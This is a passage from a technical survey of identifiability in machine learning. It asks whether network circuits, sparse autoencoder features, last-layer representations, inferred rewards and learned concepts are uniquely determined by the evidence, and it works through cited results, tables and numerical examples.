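One method for testing whether two networks share an interpretation makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a network's representations are closer, after the best linear map, to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer in about half the comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the score is 1 if the variant is closer in 10, 0.5 if it is closer in 15, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

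Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected broad similarities between programs.

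Sun and Toneva compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task with two names. The average score was 0.13 between the families, 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the result is reliable, someone could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But to make the variants, they altered components outside circuits that those earlier studies had found. The method therefore doesn't require interpreting a circuit, but it still depends on the choice of circuit, which may not be unique.

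### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Circuits are hard to interpret if their neurons respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find units that are easier to interpret. It approximates the activations x by Dz, where the columns of the dictionary D are the directions of the features and the code z lists how active each feature is. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has entries, but at most k features are active at once.

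Even with a known dictionary, the code may not be unique. For example, three features in two dimensions might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only one feature can be active, the activations (0.6, 0.8) must come from the third. If two can be active, they could also be 0.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second.

In general, suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k active features, give the same activations. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, the two codes must be equal. When reconstructions are only approximate, codes that are far apart must also have reconstructions that are far apart. The usual requirement is that, for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If γ is 0.5 and two reconstructions differ by 0.1, the codes differ by at most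 0.2.

A simple way to guarantee independence is incoherence, which means that no two features point in similar directions. For features of length 1, it is enough for every pair to have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). This test is too strict for typical sparse autoencoders. With k = 40, the limit is about 0.013, but two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.036. The codes may still be unique, but proving it requires a less strict condition.

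When the dictionary is also unknown, the features must occur in varied combinations for the data to identify them. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active together in some texts, and features 1 and 3 in others. Activations from the first group fill one plane and those from the second fill another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If features 1 and 2 only ever occurred together, the data would determine their plane but not which two directions in it were the features.

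Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a strong uniqueness theorem of this kind. They assume that the activations are exactly sparse combinations of features, that the dictionary keeps codes apart as above, and that every combination of k features occurs with enough variety. Under these assumptions, any well-behaved dictionary of the same size that describes each activation exactly with at most k features is a reordering of the original. A smaller dictionary can describe the activations exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2k features. The last assumption is demanding because it covers even combinations that no one would ever write about.

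### What separate training runs find

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how stable the features are. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees.

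By this measure, two runs on Pythia-160M with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them, and two runs on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent. About 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia run had no counterpart in any of eight other runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. An older design that penalises the total size of the code was more stable than the common TopK design, which keeps only the k largest entries.

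At least one of the unshared features was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Predictions of its activity based on a written description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the most similar feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss. If they are right, the features may still be identifiable, since the dictionary with the lowest loss might be unique. But the experiment shows that one ordinary training run does not reliably find that dictionary.

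### Recovery theorems and their tests

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) introduce a training algorithm that adjusts a threshold for each feature so that the feature is active neither too often nor too rarely. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the true features if the activations are sparse combinations of them with nonnegative weights and meet some further statistical conditions. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version learned more consistent features across runs than TopK did. The theorem does not show that this model's activations meet the conditions.

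Stable features are also not enough if the codes can vary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different features, as in the example with three directions. They also prove that two runs have nearly the same features and codes, up to order and sign, when four conditions hold:

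- Reconstruction error is low.
- The dictionary approximately preserves the lengths of codes built from the active features of any two inputs.
- Features occur in varied combinations.
- Their values vary enough within each combination.

The second condition is easier to check than the usual one because it covers only combinations that occur in the data.

They modified TopK in three steps and compared separate runs. The overlap in the table is the number of matched features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

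| Model | Overlap, artificial data | Error, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.447 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Also a penalty for length distortion | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Also a multi-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data built from a true dictionary, the full method was almost perfectly stable. On Pythia it had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap. An overlap of 0.375 means about 22 of the 40 active features agree. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to optimisation. Another possible cause is that real activations are not exactly sparse combinations of 4,096 features. The error on Pythia is also more than 100 times the error on the artificial data, so a theorem about low error guarantees much less there.

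Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the true features still recovers the most frequent ones. The dictionary is guaranteed to recover a feature if that feature is active more often than a constant times the combined frequency of the features that do not fit. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different data, should therefore share their most frequent features.

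These predictions were tested on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, the share was at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent.

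This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because the proportion of shared features can fall as the total grows, even while their number rises. For example, 42 per cent of 33,000 is about 14,000, and 30 per cent of 131,000 is about 39,000, although the two percentages come from different language models. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine runs.

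However, the theorem does not predict a figure as high as 70 per cent. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number of features it guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. A match is also easier to find in a larger dictionary than in one of equal size, because there are more candidates. These results concern agreement between dictionaries, which is statistical identifiability, and do not show that the language model itself uses the shared features.

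Peng and colleagues also predicted that broad features would return in large enough dictionaries. Earlier work had found that as a dictionary grows, a feature such as "starts with a" often splits into narrower ones, such as "starts with ab". In Peng and colleagues' tests, the broad feature got worse at first and then recovered, as predicted. But the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, so such splitting may come mostly from setting k, the number of active features allowed, too low.

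### Learning from differences between texts

A language model may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is why sparse autoencoders need large dictionaries. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by training on the difference between two texts' activations. If the activations are a linear function Ac of the concepts c, their difference is A times the change in c, and every concept that stays the same cancels out. The method then has to recover only the concepts that change in at least one pair, and it needs no labels for which concepts changed in which pair.

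If the changing concepts have linearly independent directions, an autoencoder that reconstructs the differences perfectly recovers the changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear map. This assumption means there can be no more changing concepts than dimensions. If the average number of nonzero entries in the encoding is also limited to the true average number of changes, only the order and scale of the recovered changes remain undetermined.

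Suppose the changing concepts are language and formality, and equal numbers of pairs differ in language only, in formality only and in both. The true description, with one entry for each concept, has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 nonzero entries on average. If the second entry is instead the sum of language and formality, the average is (2 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.67. If the entries are the sum and the difference of the two concepts, both are nonzero in almost every pair, and the average is 2. Only the true concepts, possibly reordered or rescaled, meet the limit of 1.33.

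If both concepts changed in every pair, the true description would also average 2, but almost any mixture would score equally well, so the two concepts could not be separated. The theorem therefore requires that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one pair where the first stays fixed. The size of the changes must also vary continuously.

A partial failure can affect the concepts unequally. Suppose some pairs of texts differ only in language and the rest differ in both language and formality, so formality never changes alone. The direction for language is still identifiable, but the direction for formality is not, because adding any multiple of the language direction to it gives an equally sparse description. Someone who used the resulting direction to make a text more formal might also change its language.

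Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the recovered changes had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a large public sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for a supervised linear probe. On data about refusals, the MCCs were 0.62 for the method, 0.61 for the public autoencoder and 0.90 for the supervised probe.

The theorem also assumes that the number of changing concepts is known, but the experiments used as many entries as the activations have dimensions. Increasing the number of entries beyond the number of changing concepts substantially lowered the MCC but made steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output) more accurate. Accurate steering apparently does not always require the closest match to individual concepts.

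### Uses that tolerate several explanations

Some researchers accept that explanations are not unique but argue that they can still be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind over distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues objected that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the network. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network's behaviour.

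Whether this defence works depends on the use. In a position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues propose the minimum identifiability needed for three uses. Classifying inputs from a network's activations still works under any invertible linear map and shift, since a linear classifier can adapt to it. Steering requires identifying the block of directions that belongs to a concept, but directions within that block can be mixed. Editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual components, because editing a mixed component would change something else as well.

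The defence holds for predicting a network's answers on the kinds of input already tested, since either small circuit in the hand-built XOR network predicts them perfectly. The defence fails for someone who wants to remove the behaviour. Deleting h₁ and h₂ changes none of the answers, because h₃ and h₄ still produce them.

A learned dictionary of features is weakest when the aim is a complete inventory. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so check that the model will never lie. But a feature that helps the model deceive people could be among those that appear in only one run out of nine, and a search of a dictionary from another run would miss it.

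## When the assumptions hold only approximately

Most of the theorems so far assume unlimited data, a perfectly minimised loss and a correct model of how the evidence arises. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly, so a theorem is useful in practice only if small departures from its assumptions lead to small errors in its conclusion.

### Robust identifiability

A quantity is robustly identifiable if nearly equal evidence implies nearly equal values. More precisely, for every permitted error ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two candidates whose evidence differs by less than δ have values that differ by less than ε. If the quantity is identifiable only up to a transformation, we compare the values after applying the transformation of that kind that brings them closest together.

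Even if exact evidence identifies a quantity, a small error in the evidence can cause a large error in the inferred quantity. Suppose a hidden number m ≥ 0 produces the evidence e^(−m). The exact evidence determines m, since m is minus the logarithm of the evidence. But m = 10 gives 0.000045 and m = 20 gives 0.000000002, so if the measurement can be off by 0.0001, a reading of 0 fits every m above about 9.2. With the same measurement error, a reading of 0.5 determines m to within about 0.0002, so the problem arises mainly when m is large.

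How precisely we can determine m also depends on how we measure differences in the evidence. If the instrument were accurate to within 1 per cent of the reading, we would know m to within about 0.01 everywhere. The same issue arises with neural networks, because many of the probabilities they output are close to zero.

### Close predictions, different representations

Two models with identical predictions have the same last-layer representation up to an invertible linear map, provided the labels are numerous and varied enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their representations are close to linearly related. For one input, the KL divergence between predictions p and p′ is the sum of p log(p/p′) over all labels. It equals the extra loss from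 predicting p′ when the labels follow p, so ordinary training minimises it.

The proof constructs two models. In the first, every label has a vector of length ρ, and each input's representation is closer in direction to its own label's vector than to any other label's. The second model permutes the label vectors and moves each input's representation along with its label's vector. As ρ grows, both models give the same label a probability approaching 1 for every input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The representations do not change as ρ grows, and for a suitable permutation no linear map relates the first model's representations to the second's.

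Here is a small case with four equally common classes. Each label's vector is ρ times the representation of its class.

| Class | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

With ρ = 10, both models give the label "cat" a probability of 0.9999 for an image of a cat. The first model gives "dog" a probability of 0.000045 and "truck" 0.000000002, and the second swaps these two values. The KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.00045, and it falls to 0.00000004 with ρ = 20. But a linear map that keeps the cat at (1, 0) must also keep (−1, 0) fixed, so it cannot move the truck from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

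The difference affects whether a linear probe can separate animals from vehicles. In the first model it can, because the sum of the two coordinates is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. In the second, the animals lie on both sides of the origin along one axis and the vehicles on both sides along the other, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four classes right. Both models have a loss of about 0.00009, so getting very close to the minimum loss does not remove the ambiguity.

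In the paper's simulations of such pairs, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations also showed that models can perform similarly with different representations. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the average correlation between the representations was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between these two networks was about 1.1, so they do not show that models with nearly identical predictions can have different representations.

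### A distance that controls the representation

The paper proposes another distance, based on how much the difference between two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies. If this distance is at most ε and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is their number of dimensions. Since the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

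Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. They subtract the mean from each model's list of scores (logits) and take the root mean squared distance d between the two lists. They prove that

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's scores in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. In the example with four classes, d² = 2ρ² and μ = ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ, and the actual correlation is 0.5. If d were a tenth of ρ, the correlation would have to be at least 0.995.

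A small KL divergence does limit d if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some τ > 0, because d² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with 50,000 possible tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is too weak for practical use.

They tested the two measures in distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs.

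| Data | Student minimises | Label accuracy (%) | Average correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 99.9 | 0.580 |
| Artificial | Squared logit distance | 99.9 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 49.3 | 0.763 |

On a third dataset, of bird images, the teacher's representation also encoded 33 attributes such as crest colour. Linear probes on the KL-trained students identified the attribute only slightly more often than the 3 per cent expected by chance. For students trained on the average absolute difference between logits, probe accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's, although these students predicted labels less accurately than the KL-trained students.

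These results are good evidence for matching logits when a student should keep the teacher's representation, but weaker evidence about the effect of a small KL divergence. On the artificial data and the bird data, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the gap between the two groups comes from how well each loss trains.

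### Near-identifiability of inner layers

Nelson and colleagues weaken the conclusion of identifiability rather than its assumptions. A representation is near-identifiable if any two exact minimisers of the loss agree up to a permitted transformation and an error of at most ε. Their theorem shows that inner layers are near-identifiable as long as the later layers barely distort distances.

Those later layers, here called the decoder, are bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if they never multiply a distance by more than 1 + L or by less than 1/(1 + L). The theorem requires this only locally. If two runs give the same outputs through such decoders, the distances between inputs must be nearly the same in both representations. If the distances were exactly the same, the representations would differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Because they are only nearly the same, there can also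 be an error, and the bound given earlier for it is proportional to √(2L + L²). With a distortion of 1 per cent (L = 0.01), this factor is already about 0.14.

Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction by training pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. They controlled the distortion through α, the slope each unit applies to negative inputs. With three layers, the decoder's constant is at most 1/α³, which is 1 for α = 1 and 1.37 for α = 0.9. As predicted, pairs with less distortion had more similar representations.

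They then used ICA to remove the remaining rotation in larger pretrained models. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, the average distance between representations was 0.197 after reordering the coordinates and 0.109 after the best combination of rotation, reflection, shift and rescaling. ICA reduced the distance from 0.197 to 0.145 without comparing the two models, which is 59 per cent of the reduction that the best combination achieved. For two runs of Pythia-160M, ICA achieved only 25 per cent of that reduction.

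Recovering the true factors takes more assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. Moving a white square across a black image, for example, nearly preserves distances because each small step changes the same number of pixels. On four image datasets with known factors, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA averaged 0.65 for keeping factors separate, compared with 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for the best specialised method. But on the only dataset of real photographs, it scored 0.44 and the best specialised method scored 0.51. All these scores are best cases, because the researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings.

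Nelson and colleagues' largest application was to microscope images of cells. Biologists alter a gene and look for changes in the cells, but images also differ between laboratories, microscopes and plates. Using representations from OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for such images, they trained classifiers to distinguish altered from unaltered cells and tested them on plates absent from the training data. For the gene *MTOR*, the AUC was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening (which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable) and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 0.679.

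ICA improved on whitening for all six genes, but most of the gain came from whitening each time. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit when a coordinate carries a single kind of information. The gain shows that the new coordinates are more useful for this task, but not that they are the true biological factors, whose values nobody knows.

The theorem's bi-Lipschitz condition is hard to check in a large network, and the theorem does not cover limited data or imperfect training.

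### Errors in the assumed choice rule

An analyst inferring rewards can have exact evidence about behavior but assume the wrong choice rule. Suppose a person with reward R* follows rule g, but the analyst assumes rule f. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out when R is still good enough, meaning that it either has the same optimal policies as R* or ranks all policies in the same order.

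| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A wrong amount of noise | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum entropy (a bonus for varied choices) | A wrong size of bonus | A wrong size of bonus, and others with no simple description |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

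Under the Boltzmann assumption, assuming the wrong amount of noise is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, apart from changes that do not affect the ranking. The assumption is also robust to many other errors because the analyst takes the most frequent action to be the best one. An analyst who assumes perfect optimality treats every observed action as a best action, so even a rare slip leads to a wrong inference.

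Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For all three choice rules, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, as long as actions have some effect on the next state. The same is true of errors in the dynamics.

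In a numerical version of their example, a traveller can go directly to a destination or make a stopover. The direct trip is worth 1 and each leg of the longer trip is worth 0, so the traveller goes directly. The traveller's discount factor is 0.90, but the analyst assumes 0.91.

| Step or route | True reward | An inferred reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trip | 1 | 1 |
| Start to stopover | 0 | 182 |
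| Stopover to destination | 0 | −200 |
| Whole detour, discounted at 0.91 | 0 | 182 − 182 = 0 |
| Whole detour, discounted at 0.90 | 0 | 182 − 180 = 2 |

The inferred reward differs from the true one by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.91, so the analyst cannot rule it out. With the correct discount factor, however, the inferred reward favours the detour.

An agent that planned with the same wrong discount factor would still go directly. In general, making the same error when inferring the reward and when planning with it reproduces the person's best actions in the original environment. The harm comes from correcting the discount factor later or using the reward in a different environment.

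The example also works only with extreme rewards. The detour is better than the direct trip only if the penalty on the second leg exceeds 100 when the discount factor is off by 0.01, or 1,000 when it is off by 0.001. If the analyst knew that the reward for each step was between -10 and 10, an error of 0.01 could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must contain the true reward.

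An error in the dynamics does harm because reward can be redistributed among the possible outcomes of an action, as with the farmer's rewards for rain and drought. In Skalse and Abate's example, an analyst wrongly thinks a floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. Rewards of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal would then average 1, so the analyst can't distinguish them from a reward of 1 for any step to the right. On the actual floor the step always goes straight, so the first set of rewards gives −1 and the second gives 1.

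Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who values one option 0.01 above another picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. Estimating the rate to within 0.25 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 154,000 choices. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous choice rule is robust to small changes in the policy by their measure. The practical loss can still be small, because the measure is relative to how much is at stake. Reversing this person's preference gives the largest possible distance, but they would lose only 0.01 in value by getting the other option.

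These are all worst-case results, and typical errors may be smaller. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which assuming the wrong choice rule led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate rule reduced them. The discount factor is still a concern, since published estimates for people vary widely and people often do not discount at a constant rate.

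### Training as a selector

When the evidence leaves an equivalence class with many members, training still returns one of them. Which one depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

In the duplicated-feature example, x₁ = x₂ throughout the data and the target equals both. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

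| Training | Final weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Gradient descent from (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Optimising w₁ fully before w₂, from (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A network with no connection to x₁ | (0, 1) |

A thousand runs of gradient descent from (0, 0) would all converge to (0.5, 0.5), although the data do not determine how to divide the weight. If the true relation uses only x₁, every run would predict 0 instead of 1 at (1, −1). More runs would not reveal this error, because they share the starting point and optimiser that caused it.

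Varying those choices is a better test. If changing only the optimiser changes the solution, and both versions fit equally well, the evidence did not determine the solution. Sparse autoencoders fail an even easier test, since changing only the random seed changes many of their features. Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because all the variants may share a preference. For example, networks that favour simple solutions may all merge several digits into one concept and so agree on a concept that nobody intended.

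When separately trained models agree, it can be hard to tell whether the agreement comes from the evidence or from training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, trucks and automobiles were neighbours in run after run, even though other clusters moved. Training may favour this arrangement, but the loss may favour it too, because a network that cannot reliably distinguish trucks from automobiles gets a lower average loss by giving both a substantial probability. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* suggests that the inductive biases of larger models may explain this.

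A training preference can help if it matches the truth. Skalse and Abate give the example of sparse rewards, which are zero for most steps. Suppose the true reward is sparse with probability 95 per cent, and the learner always picks a sparse reward if one fits the observed behaviour. If the assumed choice rule is robust among sparse rewards, the inferred reward is good enough with probability at least 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure has to come from prior knowledge about rewards, because other rewards fit the behaviour equally well.

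## Which results carry over between the areas

Papers on latent factors, concepts, rewards and network features often use the same phrases, such as "identifiable up to a linear map". The table compares what researchers in each area try to recover, what evidence they use and which assumption their results depend on most.

| Area | Hidden object | Evidence | Remaining ambiguity | Assumption that carries the result |
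|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factors | Factors behind the observations | Observations from several environments | Order, and an invertible function of each factor | Each observation determines its factors, whose distributions vary enough |
| Concepts | Concept extractor, sometimes also the inference layer | Labels | All reasoning shortcuts, or only order and renaming if there are none | The input determines the concepts, which determine the label |
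| Last-layer representations | Representation and label vectors | Probabilities of all labels | An invertible linear map | Scores are inner products, and the labels are varied enough |
| Rewards, known choice rule | Reward function | One noisy agent's policy | One free number per state | Known choice rule, dynamics and discount factor |
| Rewards, unknown choice rule | Choice rule and reward | A complete policy | Any reward | Normative assumptions, which behaviour cannot test |
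| Attributions | Credit for each feature | The function itself | None, once someone has chosen the method and the output | The chosen axioms and value function |
| Sparse features | Dictionary and codes | Activations | Order and scale | Activations are exact sparse combinations of features, which occur in varied combinations |
| Circuits | Algorithm and its location | Outputs and interventions | Often many algorithms | A restriction on the alignment maps |

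Five ideas recur in several rows. Whether a theorem transfers along with the idea depends on whether its assumptions hold in the new area.

### The softmax shift

A softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₖ for an input x into probabilities pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ). Adding the same number c(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c(x)), so no probability changes. Conversely, suppose scores s and s′ give the same probabilities. Then sᵢ′ − sⱼ′ = sᵢ − sⱼ for every i and j, since both sides equal log(pᵢ/pⱼ), so sᵢ′ − sᵢ is the same for every i. Two sets of scores for x therefore give the same probabilities exactly when one is the other plus a constant, whatever the scores represent.

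In a reward model, x is a prompt and the scores are the rewards of its replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, states the shift as a proposition about preference data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use it in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) to work out which features of a prompt a reward model can ignore. A feature that adds the same amount to every reply's reward cancels out, but they argue that few features do this. Suppose the reward is −(z − t)², where z is a reply's conciseness and the ideal t is 0.8 for a summary and 0.3 for a story. If the task is a summary, a reply with z = 0.8 has a reward of 0 and one with z = 0.3 has a reward of −0.25. If the task is a story, the two rewards are swapped. The preferred reply depends on the type of task, so a reward model has to take the task into account.

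For a Boltzmann policy, x is a state s and the scores are Q(s, a)/λ. The policy therefore determines Q up to a number c(s) for each state. Getting from Q to the reward takes another step, because Q includes the value of what follows. In the version with a bonus for varied choices, Cao and colleagues give the value of a state as V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), so adding c(s) to every Q(s, a) also adds c(s) to V(s). The reward is Q(s, a) minus γ times the average V of the next state, so it changes by

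c(s) − γ × (the average of c over the next state).

This is potential shaping with Φ = −c. Setting c to 0 for town A and −10 for town B gives the shaped rewards in the earlier example. If the process ends after one choice, only c(s) remains, as in a reward model. The dynamics matter only when deriving rewards from Q, so an analyst who has them wrong can still find the right class of Q but will derive the wrong class of rewards.

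In a classifier, c can be any differentiable function of the image, so it can change the gradient of a logit arbitrarily. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a network slightly by summing the activations at position (0, 0) of the last pooling layer and adding the total to every logit. Attributions based on a single logit then depend strongly on that position, although the loss stays the same.

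The shift also affects tests that remove pixels to evaluate an attribution map. If such a test measures the change in a logit, the result depends on c. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

Last-layer representations allow much less freedom. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that the only shift possible there comes from adding the same vector v to every label vector, which adds f(x)·v to every score. The shift is therefore linear in the representation f(x), so a 768-dimensional representation leaves 768 free numbers instead of one for every input.

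Adding the same constant to every option's score for a given input leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. This result holds in all three areas because its proof uses only the softmax formula. The areas differ in what they then compute from the scores, but in each of them the added constant doesn't affect comparisons between options for the same input.

### Variation across environments

A second environment helps for the same reason in every area. Suppose a candidate m produces evidence E₁(m) in one environment and E₂(m) in another. A rival fits all the evidence if and only if it produces the same evidence as m in both environments, so the remaining candidates are the intersection of m's two equivalence classes. The argument requires only that the hidden object is the same in both environments.

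For rewards, intersecting what each agent leaves undetermined leads to the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. With n states, the changes to the reward that cannot be detected from one noisy agent's behaviour form an n-dimensional space. Call the spaces for two agents U₁ and U₂. The columns of the stacked matrix span U₁ + U₂ (all sums of a member of each), so the rank of the matrix is the dimension of U₁ + U₂, and the intersection of U₁ and U₂ has dimension 2n − rank. The intersection always contains the change that adds a constant to every reward, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In the investment model, with 400 states and a rank of 552, two agents leave 800 − 552 = 248 free numbers, compared with 400 for one agent.

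Observing more agents can stop narrowing the set of rewards consistent with all of them before only one reward is left. In the windy grid, a fifth agent added no information beyond the first four, and Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of useful agents depends on how many directions the wind can take. The remaining ambiguity may be harmless. In the investment model, observing agents at two levels of random variation in productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict the best behaviour at a level of 0.6, although the reward was not identifiable.

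An assumption about the reward narrows the class of possible rewards in the same way as another environment does. In the investment model, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the three known quantities ruled out even adding a constant to it, because no weighted sum of those quantities is constant.

In concept learning, the environments are tasks that share an extractor. For models with given rules, Bortolotti and colleagues cite the corresponding result that fitting several tasks is equivalent to fitting one task that combines all the rules. Suppose a model reads digits from 0 to 3. One task labels each digit as odd or even, and another labels it as small (0 or 1) or large (2 or 3). With the rules given, 16 readings fit each task, but only the correct one fits both. If the model also learns the rules, 84 readings fit each task and 24 fit both. These 24 are the ways to rename four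 digits, so the two tasks identify the digits up to their names.

The conditions for different areas look alike when set side by side.

| Area | What varies | What stays the same | Variation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factors | Distribution of the factors | Mixing function | nk linearly independent differences from a baseline, for n factors with k statistics each |
| Rewards | Dynamics or discount factor | Reward | Rank 2n − 1 for two agents and n states |
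| Concepts | Rule for the label | Concept extractor | Only the correct reading, or a renaming of it, fits every task |
| Paired texts | Which concepts change | Directions of the concepts | For each concept, every other one changes in some pair where it stays fixed |

All four conditions fail when two things always vary together, as sentiment and topic do in Joshi and colleagues' example for paired texts.

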